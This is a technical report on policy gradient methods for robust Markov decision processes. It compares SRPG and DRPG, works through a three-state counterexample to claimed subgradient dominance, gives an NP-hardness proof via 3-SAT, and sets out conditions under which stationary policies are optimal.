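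For the KL penalty, they switch to an algorithm that fits the values directly from recorded data. Its sample bound contains the factor (e^(β/(1−γ))/β)², which is smallest at β = 1−γ. At γ = 0.9 the factor is about 740 for β = 0.1 and almost 500 million for β = 1, so the amount of data required by the bound grows quickly as the adversary becomes more powerful.

### Why simultaneous steps can cycle

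Single-loop methods avoid a full search for the worst-case model before each policy step. The simplest is gradient descent-ascent, which repeatedly takes one gradient step on the policy and one on the model. It can fail on very simple functions.

Let one player choose x to minimise xy and the other choose y to maximise it. The solution is x = y = 0. With step size η, simultaneous steps give

x ← x − ηy, y ← y + ηx.

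The new squared distance from the origin is (x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²), so the iterates spiral outwards. At η = 0.1, the distance grows from 1 to 1.64 in 100 steps. If the second player updates using the new x, the quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays constant, and the iterates circle the solution forever. A smaller step size only slows the motion.

The two-state example behaves the same way. With mixtures of P₁ and P₂, the return near p = 1/2 is 8.18 − 2.98m(p − 1/2), which is xy up to a constant and a sign. The policy moves towards the safe action for the current model, the model then shifts against that action, and the two keep adjusting in response to each other.

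### The single-loop method SRPG

Lin and colleagues stop the cycling by tying both players to slowly moving averages of their own past. Their Single-loop Robust Policy Gradient method (SRPG) works with the function

χ = J_P(π) + (r₁/2)‖π − π̃‖² − (r₂/2)‖P − P̃‖²,

where π̃ and P̃ are the averages. Each iteration makes four updates:

1. π ← projection of π − α[∇_π J_P(π) + r₁(π − π̃)] onto the valid policies.
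2. P ← projection of P + ω[∇_P J_P(π) − r₂(P − P̃)] onto 𝒫, using the new π.
3. π̃ ← π̃ + b₁(π − π̃).
4. P̃ ← P̃ + b₂(P − P̃).

Here α and ω are step sizes, and b₁ and b₂ are averaging rates between 0 and 1. The method returns one of the averages π̃, picked at random from the run.

For xy with r₁ = r₂ = 1 and the averages held fixed at (x̃, ỹ), the modified function has a single solution, x = (x̃ − ỹ)/2 and y = (x̃ + ỹ)/2, and small descent-ascent steps now converge to it. Its squared distance from the origin is half that of (x̃, ỹ), so moving the averages towards it also moves them towards the true solution, the origin. SRPG updates the averages without waiting for x and y to converge. With all four rates at 0.1 and a start at (1, 0), the distance from (x, y) to the origin falls to roughly a quarter in 100 steps and below 0.02 in 300.

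The added quadratic terms introduce no permanent bias, because each term and its gradient are zero once the iterate equals its average. The policy's moving average roughly follows gradient descent on the Moreau envelope.

Lin and colleagues prove that after about 1/ε⁴ iterations, some average π̃ is within ε of its proximal point. They also show that at a similar stage the pair (π, P) is nearly stationary as a game, meaning that neither player can gain much to first order by moving alone. This guarantees only that π is within about √ε of its proximal point, so the method outputs the average instead.

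DRPG has the same bound on the number of policy steps. But if each search for a worst-case model takes 1/ε² projected gradient steps, DRPG needs about 1/ε⁶ projections onto 𝒫 in total, compared with 1/ε⁴ for SRPG. The proof for SRPG requires a convex s-rectangular set, so that the adversary has no suboptimal stationary points. Lin and colleagues also claim global optimality, but this claim depends on the same disputed step as the one for DRPG.

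The theory also requires r₁ and r₂ to be large enough that χ is convex in π and concave in P. In one of the experimental settings, with six actions, γ = 0.95 and costs of up to 5, the general constants require r₁ to exceed 450,000. But the smallest policy step size in the experiments was 0.01, and with that step any r₁ above 200 makes the first update overshoot. The runs could have met the theorem's conditions only if the true curvature was more than 2,000 times smaller than the bound.

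### SRPG against DRPG

The first comparison covered eight tasks, using Garnet problems with 5 states and 6 actions or 10 states and 5 actions, and s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets. Each method ran from ten starting points. SRPG reached low worst-case returns faster on every task, and its curves were smoother, while DRPG's sometimes oscillated.

The comparison disadvantages DRPG, though. Both methods had the same total number of updates to the policy and the model, either 500 or 1,000, and DRPG could use up to 200 of them on a single search for the worst-case model. If every search ran to its limit, DRPG made only about five policy steps in a run of 1,000. The searches also used projected gradient ascent, although robust value iteration is much faster on small rectangular problems. The result supports choosing SRPG over DRPG when the inner solver is slow, but it does not show that SRPG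 is better than DRPG with a fast solver.

The inventory experiments are more convincing because they use the same kind of parameterised adversary as DRPG's own inventory test, and value iteration isn't available for that kind of adversary. Lin and colleagues parameterised the policy as well, a setting the convergence theorem doesn't cover. They gave DRPG 15,000 updates and measured how long SRPG took to reach the same objective value. Across seven problem sizes, from 200 to 500 states and 20 to 50 actions, SRPG was between 2.4 and 15 times faster.

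SRPG has two step sizes, two averaging rates and two quadratic weights to tune, whereas plain subgradient descent has one step size. SRPG also never computes an accurate worst case, so the logged J_P(π) may be far below Φ(π).

### Which method to use

For a short list of models, the soft maximum is usually the easiest to get working, and its bias is easy to bound. Whatever objective training minimises, the final choice among saved policies should be based on an accurate evaluation of Φ.

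| Method | Suitable problems | Bias relative to Φ | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain subgradient steps | any set with a reliable search for the worst-case model | none | a full search at every step; the step size must shrink unless the set is sa-rectangular |
| Soft maximum over models | finite lists | at most log(m)/σ | returns and gradients for every model; a small σ can give a poor policy |
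| Ordinary policy gradient with discount γ(1−R) | contamination sets | none in the optimal policy | makes the planner short-sighted |
| KL charge at every step | no clear uncertainty set, or a planner averse to risk | solves a different problem | gradients are hard to estimate from nominal data |
| SRPG | convex s-rectangular sets where the search for the worst-case model is slow | none once the averages settle | six parameters to tune; no accurate worst case during the run |

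## Stationary policies that are not optimal

Projected subgradient descent on Φ eventually passes near a stationary policy, but a nearly stationary policy is not always nearly optimal. Several papers on robust MDPs had taken it as proved that such a policy is nearly optimal for every compact uncertainty set. In April 2026, Kitamura and colleagues refuted this with an example that has three states and two models.

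### The claim

Wang and colleagues stated it in terms of the Moreau envelope. If every state has positive starting probability, then for any compact uncertainty set

Φ(π) − Φ(π⋆) ≤ C ‖∇Φ_λ(π)‖ with λ = 1/(2ℓ),

where C depends on the size of the problem, the discount factor and how unevenly the starting probabilities cover the states. Together with the convergence rate for the envelope gradient, this would bring DRPG within ε of the best worst-case return in about 1/ε⁴ steps. The theorem doesn't require rectangularity, only an accurate search for the worst-case model.

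Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, claimed the stronger property of subgradient dominance,

Φ(π) − Φ(π⋆) ≤ D G(π).

Here G(π) is the smallest stationarity gap among the subgradients of Φ at π, and D is a constant. With a single model, this is the gradient dominance that Agarwal and colleagues proved.

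The claim looked compatible with known hardness results. The best-known result for general uncertainty sets concerns the difficulty of finding the worst-case model for a given policy, and both theorems assume that the algorithm already has that model.

### Where the proofs go wrong

Both proofs start from a correct observation. Let P₁, P₂, … be worst-case models for π, and let G_k be the stationarity gap of π under P_k alone. Since π⋆ costs at most Φ(π⋆) under every model, gradient dominance for P_k gives

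Φ(π) − Φ(π⋆) ≤ D G_k for every k.

So a policy that is nearly stationary under any one of its worst-case models is nearly optimal. But at a kink, stationarity means only that some weighted average of the models' gradients has a small gap. The gap of an average can be much smaller than every individual gap G_k, because the best change of policy under one model may be bad under another. Finishing the proof would require bounding the individual gaps by the gap of the average, and no such bound holds in general.

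Wang and colleagues try to get there by averaging the inequalities. Let ξ be the weighted average of the gradients ∇J_{P_k}, and let π_k be the best policy to move towards under P_k. The right-hand side then contains the inner products of π_k − π with −∇J_{P_k}. To pull out a common factor, they replace every entry of π_k − π by the largest one. This would be a valid upper bound if the other vector had non-negative entries. But costs are never negative here, so neither are the entries of the gradient, and −∇J_{P_k} has none above zero. Making the entries of π_k − π larger therefore makes the product smaller. Up to positive constants, the resulting chain is

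0 ≤ Φ(π) − Φ(π⋆) ≤ ⟨**1**, −ξ⟩ ≤ √(SA) ‖∇Φ_λ‖,

where **1** is the vector of ones and the policy π in the chain is the proximal point. The middle term is minus the sum of non-negative numbers. As Kitamura and colleagues point out, the chain can hold only if the proximal point is already optimal.

The 2024 proof by Kitamura and colleagues fails at a different line. It correctly bounds the excess cost by D times the smallest G_k, and then equates two quantities:

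- the smallest gap of any single model's gradient, and
- the smallest gap of any weighted average of those gradients.

The justification for the equality is Sion's minimax theorem, which allows one to swap a minimum and a maximum when, among other conditions, both are taken over convex sets. If the swap were valid, the equality would follow. For a fixed change of policy, the first-order decrease is linear in the gradient, so its minimum over a list of gradients equals its minimum over all their averages. However, the theorem doesn't justify the swap for the list itself, because the set of policies is convex but a list of two different gradients isn't.

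A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and y is either −1 or 1. For each y, the largest value of xy is 1, so the minimum over y of the maximum over x is 1. If y may be any number between −1 and 1, then y = 0 makes xy zero for every x, and this minimum drops to 0.

The same thing happens at p = 1/2 in the two-state example. The gap is 1.49 under each model and zero for the average of the two gradients. There the policy is optimal anyway, so the mistake does no harm. (Toshinori Kitamura is the first author of both the 2024 paper and the refutation, which has an appendix explaining the error in the earlier proof.)

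### The three-state counterexample

The counterexample has states s₁, s₂ and s₊. Each step in s₊ costs 1, and the other two states are free. The discount factor is 0.9, and the process starts in s₁ or s₂ with probability 0.45 each and in s₊ with probability 0.1. All transitions are deterministic:

| State | Action | Next state under P₁ | Next state under P₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | a₁ | s₁ | s₂ |
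| s₁ | a₂ | s₊ | s₁ |
| s₂ | a₁ | s₁ | s₂ |
| s₂ | a₂ | s₂ | s₊ |
| s₊ | either | s₂ | s₁ |

P₂ is P₁ with s₁ and s₂ swapped. The set {P₁, P₂} isn't rectangular, because the adversary has to switch the transition probabilities of all three states together.

Always choosing a₁ is optimal. This policy takes the process to s₁ under P₁, or to s₂ under P₂, and keeps it there. The only cost comes from runs that start in s₊, which no policy can avoid, so the return is 0.1 under both models.

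Always choosing a₂ is worse, with a worst-case return five times the optimum. Under P₁, a process that starts in s₁ moves to s₊, incurs a cost of 1 a step later, and then stays in s₂ at no further cost. The return is 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.505, and by symmetry it is the same under P₂.

To check whether a small change helps, let x be the probability of a₁ in s₁ and y the probability of a₁ in s₂, so that always choosing a₂ is x = y = 0. The slopes there need only the action values and the expected discounted visits. Under P₁:

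- State s₁ gets 0.45 visits, all at the start. Taking a₁ there once and then returning to a₂ delays the cost by one step, which lowers it from 0.9 to 0.81. The slope in x is 0.45 × (0.81 − 0.90) = −0.0405.
- State s₂ gets 9.045 visits, because the process ends up there and stays. Taking a₁ there once sends the process to s₁, from which a₂ leads to s₊. This adds a cost of 0.81, so the slope in y is 9.045 × 0.81 = 7.33.

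Under P₂ the two slopes trade places. To first order,

J_{P₁} ≈ 0.505 − 0.0405x + 7.33y,

J_{P₂} ≈ 0.505 + 7.33x − 0.0405y.

The larger of two numbers is at least their average, so

Φ ≥ 0.505 + 3.64(x + y),

up to an error smaller than first order. Since x and y are probabilities, they can only go up from zero. Every sufficiently small change of policy therefore raises the worst-case return, and always choosing a₂ is a strict local minimum. The same argument works for any discount factor of at least 1/2.

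This also shows what is wrong with the two proofs. Under either model alone, the stationarity gap is 0.0405 and D is 1/(0.1 × 0.1) = 100, so by the correct inequality the excess cost of 0.405 is at most 4.05. For the average of the two gradients, the gap is zero, so subgradient dominance would require 0.405 ≤ 0 for any D. The policy is also its own proximal point, so the envelope gradient is zero and the bound of Wang and colleagues fails too. Their middle term, the negative of the sum of all six entries of the average gradient, is −9.1.

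### Why small steps stay trapped

Suppose projected subgradient descent starts at x = y = 0 with step size η. P₁ and P₂ tie there, so the method may use the gradient under either one or any weighted average of the two. In each case the slopes in x and y add up to 7.29, so at most one of them is negative, and the first step raises at most one of the two probabilities.

If x rises slightly while y stays at zero, P₂ becomes the only worst-case model. Its slope in x is about 7.33, roughly 180 times as steep as the slope that raised x, so the next step returns x to zero. The same step raises y a little, because P₂ has a small negative slope in y. P₁ then becomes the worst-case model, and the following step returns y to zero. With η = 0.1, the policy alternates between x ≈ 0.002, y = 0 and x = 0, y ≈ 0.002. Kitamura and colleagues prove that x and y never exceed 3η for all small enough step sizes.

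Shrinking the steps during the run only makes the policy settle on the bad local minimum. Smoothing doesn't help either, because the policy at x = y = 0 is still a strict local minimum of the smoothed objective. The soft maximum gives the two models equal weight there, so its slopes are 3.64 in both variables for every σ.

Escaping requires a large change in both states at once. If both states use a₁ with the same probability q, the two models have equal returns:

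| q | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ | 0.505 | 1.112 | 1.669 | 1.941 | 1.493 | 0.810 | 0.100 |

With mixed actions, the process keeps leaving the state in which it would be safe. On this line, runs with small steps end at the bad policy if they start below q ≈ 0.47 and at the optimum if they start above it. The uniform policy, q = 1/2, is just above this threshold, so a test run from this usual starting point would have reached the optimum without revealing the problem. This is a reason to start test runs from several policies.

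### Finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard

Could a cleverer algorithm avoid such traps? For general finite sets, no algorithm can do so in polynomial time unless P = NP. Kitamura and colleagues prove that for any fixed discount factor and any

ε < γ³ / (2(1−γ)),

finding a policy within ε of the best worst-case return is NP-hard. At γ = 0.9 the threshold is 3.645, on a scale where no return exceeds 10. The costs are known, and the uncertainty set is a finite list of models, so the worst-case return and a subgradient are easy to compute for any given policy.

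The proof encodes 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. An instance has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". The question is whether some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause. The corresponding robust MDP has a starting state, one state per clause, one state per variable, and two absorbing states, one with a cost of 0 per step and the other with a cost of 1.

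There is one model for each clause, and under the model for clause m a run goes as follows:

1. The process moves from the starting state to the state for clause m.
2. The policy picks one of the three variables in the clause, and the process moves to that variable's state.
3. The policy chooses "true" or "false" there. If the choice satisfies clause m, the process moves to the free absorbing state, and otherwise to the costly one.

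The adversary picks a clause, and the policy has to satisfy it. A memoryless policy has to make the same choice in a variable's state whichever clause the process came from. It therefore behaves like an assignment of values to the variables.

If some assignment satisfies every clause, the policy that follows it has return 0 under every model. Otherwise, rounding any policy's choice for each variable to the more probable value gives an assignment that fails some clause. For each of the three variables in that clause, the policy makes the wrong choice with probability at least 1/2. Under that clause's model, the policy is therefore in the costly state with probability at least 1/2 at every step from the third on, so its return is at least γ³/(2(1−γ)).

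When γ = 0.9, the best worst-case return is therefore either 0 or at least 3.645. An algorithm whose policy always came closer than 3.645 to the optimum would solve 3-SAT, since evaluating that policy would show which case holds. Tossing a fair coin in every variable's state gives exactly 3.645 on any instance, so it is hard to guarantee anything better than coin tosses.

The construction always begins in one state, but the convergence theorems require every state to have positive starting probability. Giving every other state a small starting probability fixes this and changes the return only slightly, so the problem stays hard for a somewhat smaller ε.

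Earlier hardness results left this case open because they covered only evaluating a policy, finding an exactly optimal one, or searching only among deterministic policies. Kitamura and colleagues also mention an older claim about approximate optimisation, but its proof isn't publicly available.

Unless P = NP, the result rules out any proof of the claimed 1/ε⁴ bound for all finite sets, including a corrected version of either flawed proof. Exact subgradients can be computed in polynomial time, so the bound would make subgradient descent a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT.

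The reduction needs as many models as there are clauses, so it doesn't show that a problem with two or three simulators is hard. It also depends on the policy having no memory, because a policy that remembered the clause could choose the right value every time and incur no penalty.

### Several cost functions and robust constraints

The problem is still hard with rectangular transitions if the adversary can also choose among several cost functions. Kitamura and colleagues prove NP-hardness for a finite sa-rectangular set of models combined with a finite list of cost functions, for any ε below γ²/(2(2−γ)), which is about 0.37 at γ = 0.9.

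This construction links the states through the costs instead of the transitions. The adversary's only choice of transition is which clause the process visits first. There is now one cost function per clause. With γ = 0.9, the cost function for clause m is 0.909 in that clause's state. In the states of the clause's three variables, which are now absorbing, it is 0.909 per step for a choice that satisfies the clause and 1 for one that doesn't. It is zero everywhere else. Because the cost in the clause's own state is positive, the adversary maximizes the total cost by sending the process to the clause that matches the cost function. The rest is the earlier problem with rescaled costs. The best worst-case return is 8.18 if some assignment satisfies every clause, and at least 8.55 otherwise.

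This case matters for robust constrained MDPs, where a policy has to keep several costs within limits under every model. A self-driving car, for example, might have to minimise travel time while keeping the expected cost of near-collisions below a limit in all road conditions. Each limit has its own cost function, so checking them all requires a maximum over cost functions as well as models. The same construction shows that deciding whether any policy meets all the limits is NP-hard, even with sa-rectangular transitions. The problem remains NP-hard if small violations are allowed, because in the hard instances either some policy meets every limit or every policy exceeds at least one limit by 0.37 or more.

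Kitamura and colleagues (2024) studied robust constrained problems. The usual approach adds the constraint violations to the objective with adjustable weights, known as Lagrange multipliers. They showed that gradient descent on this sum can get stuck. With two models, the gradients of the objective and the constraint can cancel at a policy whose weighted sum is at least 3γ/(16(1−γ)) above its minimum, or 1.69 at γ = 0.9. The error in their paper does not affect this result.

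Their remedy was to stop adding gradients. For a target cost b, they minimise the larger of the objective's excess over b and the worst constraint violation. If the minimum is at most zero, some policy achieves b within the limits, and a bisection search finds the smallest such b. Each policy step uses only the gradient of the larger quantity, so gradients cannot cancel within a single step. When the two quantities are tied, however, the steps alternate between them, which over many steps has much the same effect as averaging the gradients, so the conflict found in the sum can reappear.

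If the policy search gets stuck, the algorithm can err only by treating an achievable target as unreachable. It may then return a policy with a higher cost than necessary or report that no policy meets the limits. The user can still check a returned policy against every limit by evaluating it accurately, but can't be sure that no other policy has a much lower cost.

### DRPMD, a mirror-descent method

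Other methods also have guarantees for non-rectangular sets. Kitamura and colleagues list the policy gradient work of Li, Kuhn and Sutter among the works that relied on subgradient dominance. They also list *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, the 2024 extension of the work on DRPG.

The extension introduces Double-Loop Robust Policy Mirror Descent (DRPMD). After finding an approximate worst-case model, DRPMD updates the policy in each state separately, by minimising

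α_t Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a) + (distance between π(·|s) and the current policy in s).

If the distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, this is a projected step against the action values. Unlike a plain gradient step, it doesn't weight a state by how often the policy visits it.

The convergence theorem assumes a compact uncertainty set, full support of the starting distribution, and the same shrinking tolerances as DRPG. It also requires each step size to be at least M/(1−γ) times the previous one, where M ≥ 1 measures how much more weight a state can have in the occupancy measure than in the starting distribution. The step sizes therefore grow geometrically, at least tenfold per step at γ = 0.9, although the text calls them linearly increasing. The conclusion is that the best policy found in T steps is within a constant divided by T of the optimum, which would be much faster than DRPG's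 1/ε⁴ bound.

Unlike the 2023 proof, this one starts from a standard mirror-descent inequality in each state rather than from the Moreau envelope, so the wrong sign isn't the issue here. But the theorem is false as stated, because DRPMD can cycle forever on the three-state example.

Suppose the method uses the squared distance and exact worst-case models, starts from the policy that always chooses a₂, and has a first step size of 25. Suppose also that the search breaks the tie in favour of P₁.

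1. In s₁, the action values under P₁ are 0.81 for a₁ and 0.90 for a₂. The step is long enough to switch s₁ to a₁ completely. State s₂ stays with a₂.
2. Now P₂ is the worst-case model. Under it the process goes round from s₁ to s₂ to s₊ and back to s₁, at a return of 3.21. The action values favour a₂ in s₁ (2.69 against 2.99) and a₁ in s₂ (2.99 against 3.32). The next step is at least ten times as long and switches both states.
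3. This is the mirror image of the previous policy. P₁ is the worst-case model, the return is again 3.21, and the next step switches both states back.

The run's best policy is its first, with an excess cost of 0.405. The theorem's bound is about 600/T here, which falls below 0.405 within 1,500 steps. A smaller first step only delays the cycle, because later steps keep growing, and no policy along the way has a cost below 0.505.

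The cycle also shows why the reasoning for ordinary MDPs doesn't carry over to robust ones. Each switch cuts the return under the current worst-case model from 3.21 to 0.10, which would be nearly all the possible improvement if there were only one model. But the return under the other model rises to 3.21 at the same time, so the worst-case return doesn't improve.

The 2024 work makes a similar claim for softmax policies. This cycle doesn't refute it, but the hardness result makes it doubtful for general finite sets, since any such method with a polynomial running time would solve 3-SAT. Neither the three-state example nor the 3-SAT construction is s-rectangular, so neither counts against the faster rate claimed for s-rectangular sets.

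### RP2G and average costs

*Provable Policy Gradient for Robust Average-Reward MDPs Beyond Rectangularity* (Wang, Zha and colleagues, 2025) treats problems without discounting, where a policy's score is its long-run average reward per step. Its method, Robust Projected Policy Gradient (RP2G), again combines projected policy steps with a search for the worst-case model, and the search's tolerance shrinks over time. The analysis covers finite problems that are ergodic, which means roughly that the process keeps returning to every state and its long-run average doesn't depend on where it started. The paper reports that experiments confirm global convergence.

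The three-state example isn't ergodic as it stands. Under P₁, a process that always takes a₂ ends up in s₂ and never leaves. One might hope that ergodicity rules out bad local minima, but a small change to the example shows that it doesn't. At every step, let the process restart from the initial distribution with probability 1−γ = 0.1, and otherwise move as before:

P′(s′|s,a) = γP(s′|s,a) + (1−γ)μ(s′).

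Any state can now follow any other, so the problem is ergodic under both models and every policy. The long-run share of time in each state equals the discounted occupancy measure of the original problem. The average cost of each policy is therefore 0.1 times its return in the original problem, so the stationary policies and the optimal policies are unchanged.

Always choosing a₁ now costs 0.01 per step, while always choosing a₂ costs 0.0505 and is still a strict local minimum. Projected subgradient steps follow the same path as before if the step size is ten times as large, which makes up for the smaller gradients. So no proof can show that RP2G with small steps converges to the global optimum from every starting policy for all compact sets. The same conversion extends the NP-hardness result to average costs, with ε multiplied by 1−γ.

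DRPMD and RP2G both came out before the counterexample, so neither paper addresses it. A reader can check a similar theorem in the same way, by testing whether the three-state problem satisfies the theorem's assumptions and, if it does, whether the conclusion holds at x = y = 0.

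## Conditions under which a stationary policy is optimal

The three-state counterexample works only if the adversary's choices in different states are linked. Many uncertainty sets used in practice either don't link these choices or link them harmlessly, and for those sets subgradient descent finds a nearly optimal policy. Kitamura and colleagues prove this under two conditions, which cover sa-rectangular sets, uncertain costs and several kinds of penalised adversary. They leave s-rectangular sets open, but a short argument extends the result to them.

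### From subgradient dominance to a step count

Subgradient dominance with constant D means that Φ(π) − Φ(π⋆) ≤ D G(π) for every policy π, where

G(π) = min over g in ∂Φ(π) of max over π′ of Σ_{s,a} (π(a|s) − π′(a|s)) g(s,a).

The inequality guarantees that a policy with a small gap is good, but the gap can be large even for a good policy. In the two-state example, G is 1.49 right next to the optimum and drops to zero only at the kink.

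For this reason a run may never visit a policy with a small G, and the proof has to go through the proximal point π̂. Suppose the envelope gradient at π has norm e. Then some subgradient at π̂ offers a first-order decrease of at most e√(2S), so dominance puts Φ(π̂) within D√(2S)e of the optimum. Returning from π̂ to π adds at most (1−γ)e/(4√A), with the λ that Kitamura and colleagues use. Together,

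Φ(π) − Φ(π⋆) ≤ [D√(2S) + (1−γ)/(4√A)] e.

After T subgradient steps, the worst-case return of the best policy in the run is within a constant times T^(−1/4) of the optimum. On the order of 1/ε⁴ steps are therefore enough to come within ε of the optimum.

With the constants included, the bound on the number of steps grows like A⁴S² / (ε⁴ (min μ)⁴ (1−γ)¹⁸). For two equally likely states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it is about 7×10²⁶ steps, so only the exponent of ε is informative. Policy gradient needs on the order of 1/ε steps for ordinary MDPs. Nobody has shown whether the robust rate can be improved to match this.

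### Why every state needs a positive starting probability

The constant in all the results below is D = 1/((1−γ) min_s μ(s)), which is infinite if some state has zero probability of being the starting state. Dominance can then fail even with a single model. Suppose the process always starts in x, which has zero cost. Going left leads to a cost of 0.5 per step forever. Going right leads to y, which also has zero cost. In y, a good action leads to zero cost forever and a bad one leads to a cost of 1 per step forever.

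The policy that goes left in x and would choose the bad action in y is stationary but not optimal. At γ = 0.9 its cost is 4.5, and going right would raise the cost to 8.1 because the policy would then choose the bad action in y. The gradient can't correct that action, since the policy never visits y. Going right and then choosing the good action would have zero cost. If the process starts in y with probability 0.1, the return changes at rate 0.9 as the policy shifts to the good action, so gradient descent corrects the action in y first and then the one in x.

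If the process has a fixed starting state, a planner can still train with full support by spreading a share α of the starting probability evenly over all states. A policy within ε of the optimum for this altered problem is within (ε + α/(1−γ))/(1−α) of the optimum for the original problem. At γ = 0.9, setting α = 0.01 adds about 0.1 to this bound, and D is at most 1,000 times the number of states. Grand-Clément shows that, for s-rectangular sets, a single memoryless policy is best from every starting state, so an exactly optimal policy for the altered problem is also optimal for the original.

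In robust problems with rectangular sets, full support also ensures that each state has the same value under all of a policy's worst-case models. In Grand-Clément's example without full support, the policy never visits a certain state, so every model in the set attains the worst-case return, but at γ = 0.9 the value of that state ranges from −4.5 to 4.5 depending on the model.

### Uncertain costs and a single worst-case kernel

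Kitamura and colleagues let the adversary choose both the cost function c and the kernel P, so a worst case is a pair (c, P). Their single-kernel condition is that, for each policy, all worst-case pairs have the same P, though their costs may differ.

*Proof of dominance.* Let g be the subgradient with the smallest gap. It is a weighted average of the gradients under some worst-case pairs (c₁, P), …, (c_k, P). With the kernel fixed, the return is linear in the cost function, so g is also the gradient of the return under the average cost c̄. Under c̄ and P, the policy π costs exactly Φ(π), because it does so under every one of the pairs. By the same averaging, π⋆ costs at most Φ(π⋆). Gradient dominance for the ordinary MDP with cost c̄ and kernel P then gives

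Φ(π) − Φ(π⋆) ≤ J_{c̄,P}(π) − J_{c̄,P}(π⋆) ≤ D G(π). ∎

The uncertainty set needn't contain c̄. The same trick fails for kernels, because the return isn't linear in P.

The condition holds whenever the kernel is known and only the costs are uncertain, as for a shop that can forecast demand but not next year's storage prices. It holds even if the possible cost functions conflict. In an example by Kitamura and colleagues, the policy chooses once between two actions. One cost function assigns a cost of 1 to the first action and 0 to the second, and the other does the reverse. If p is the probability of the first action, the worst-case cost is max(p, 1−p), which has a kink at the optimum and no other local minimum.

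When the kernel is known, conflicts about costs do not prevent a stationary policy from being optimal. Let d(s,a) = d(s)π(a|s) be the discounted share of time that the policy spends taking action a in state s. The return is Σ d(s,a)c(s,a)/(1−γ), which is linear in the shares, so the worst case over c is convex in them. The achievable shares also form a convex set. If a policy is not optimal, moving its shares in a straight line towards the optimal ones therefore lowers the worst-case return from the first step, and with full support a small change of policy is enough to start that move. With several kernels, the same policy produces different shares under each, so this argument along a single straight line no longer applies.

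Suppose the adversary may pick any cost function within Euclidean distance β of an estimate. If we ignore the requirement that costs lie between 0 and 1, the worst-case return is the return under the estimate plus β‖d‖/(1−γ), where ‖d‖ is the Euclidean norm of the shares of discounted visits to each state-action pair. The added term penalises policies that concentrate their visits on a few states and actions. According to *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026), earlier work on coupled reward uncertainty found such a regulariser on visits and used it to obtain convergent policy gradient methods.

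Convex MDPs are also cost-robust problems. They minimise a convex function f of the shares under one known kernel, for example to imitate an expert's behaviour or to explore all states evenly. A convex function is the maximum of its tangents, and each tangent has the form Σ g(s,a)d(s,a) − b for some slopes g and constant b. The shares sum to one, so subtracting b from every entry of g turns the tangent into an ordinary expected cost. Minimising f therefore means minimising the largest of these expected costs, so dominance holds here too. If the kernel is uncertain, dominance doesn't hold with any constant of polynomial size unless P = NP, because the NP-hard problem with sa-rectangular transitions and several cost functions is a convex MDP with an uncertain kernel.

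### Action values that dominate the others

The other condition allows different worst-case kernels. It requires that, for each policy, one worst-case pair has action values at least as large as every other worst-case pair's for every state and action. Kitamura and colleagues call these largest action values a robust action-value function. Here Q̂ denotes that function and V̂ denotes its value function.

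*Proof of dominance.* Averaging over the policy's actions shows that no worst-case pair has a value above V̂ in any state. Each pair's return is the average of its value function under μ, and all worst-case pairs have the same return. Since μ is positive in every state, their value functions must all equal V̂.

Let m(s) = max_a [V̂(s) − Q̂(s,a)] be the largest one-step saving in state s under the dominating pair. It is never negative. The performance difference lemma for that pair gives

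Φ(π) − Φ(π⋆) ≤ (1/(1−γ)) max_s m(s).

The action that attains m(s) saves at least as much under every other worst-case pair, whose action values are no larger. So the pairs agree on a direction of improvement, and averaging their gradients can't cancel it. Each pair's expected discounted visits to s are at least μ(s), which means that

G(π) ≥ Σ_s μ(s)m(s) ≥ min_s μ(s) × max_s m(s).

Dividing the two bounds gives D = 1/((1−γ) min_s μ(s)) again. ∎

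On an sa-rectangular uncertainty set, a worst-case kernel must use the worst transitions for every action the policy takes with positive probability, but not necessarily for the other actions. The kernel that uses the worst transitions for every state and action gives Q̂, so the condition holds.

A worst-case kernel for a policy can assign any allowed transitions to actions the policy never takes, so following its gradient can lead to a worse policy. Suppose a traveller always takes the bridge, whose delay probability is at most 0.3, while the ferry's may be anything from 0.1 to 0.5. A kernel that sets the ferry's probability to 0.1 is a valid worst-case model for this traveller, but its gradient favours the ferry, which is worse because its delay probability can reach 0.5. The search for a worst-case kernel should therefore pick the harshest transitions for unused actions too.

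The condition also covers r-rectangular sets, where the adversary independently chooses r distributions w_i and each next-state distribution mixes them with known weights φ_i(s,a). For example, a machine's condition tomorrow might be a mixture of a light-wear and a heavy-wear distribution, in proportions that depend on its condition and workload today. The adversary chooses the two distributions once for all states. An earlier result by Goyal and Grand-Clément shows that one kernel gives the highest possible value V̂ in every state at once. Each of its factors w̄_i maximises Σ_s′ w_i(s′)V̂(s′). With full support, every worst-case kernel has the value function V̂, so

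Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + γ Σ_i φ_i(s,a) Σ_s′ w_i(s′)V̂(s′),

and replacing each w_i by w̄_i can only raise this, since the proportions φ_i(s,a) are never negative.

A stationary policy can be optimal even when the adversary's choices link states, as in the r-rectangular case. Those choices affect all states, but lowering one state's value never requires raising another's.

### Penalised adversaries

Both conditions hold if a penalty on the adversary leaves exactly one worst-case pair for each policy. The KL penalty at every step ensures this for sa-rectangular uncertainty sets. A large enough penalty on the squared distance from a nominal kernel ensures it for any convex uncertainty set, including sets that link different states.

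Dominance then holds for the penalised objective, not for Φ, so this doesn't get around the hardness result.

The soft maximum over a finite list doesn't qualify, even though its weights are unique. The weights define an average of the returns of several models, which is generally not the return under any single kernel. This is why the bad policy in the three-state example remains stationary after smoothing.

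### s-rectangular sets

In the two-state example, two kernels tie at p = 1/2, and a different action costs more under each. Neither condition holds, but Kitamura and colleagues verify dominance directly. They conjecture that dominance holds for all s-rectangular sets, and no later proof seems to have appeared. The following derivation, made for this report, shows that the conjecture is true for compact s-rectangular sets with known costs and full support.

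Fix a policy π, and let V be the solution of its worst-case Bellman equation

V(s) = max over P(·|s,·) in 𝒫_s of Σ_a π(a|s) [c(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)].

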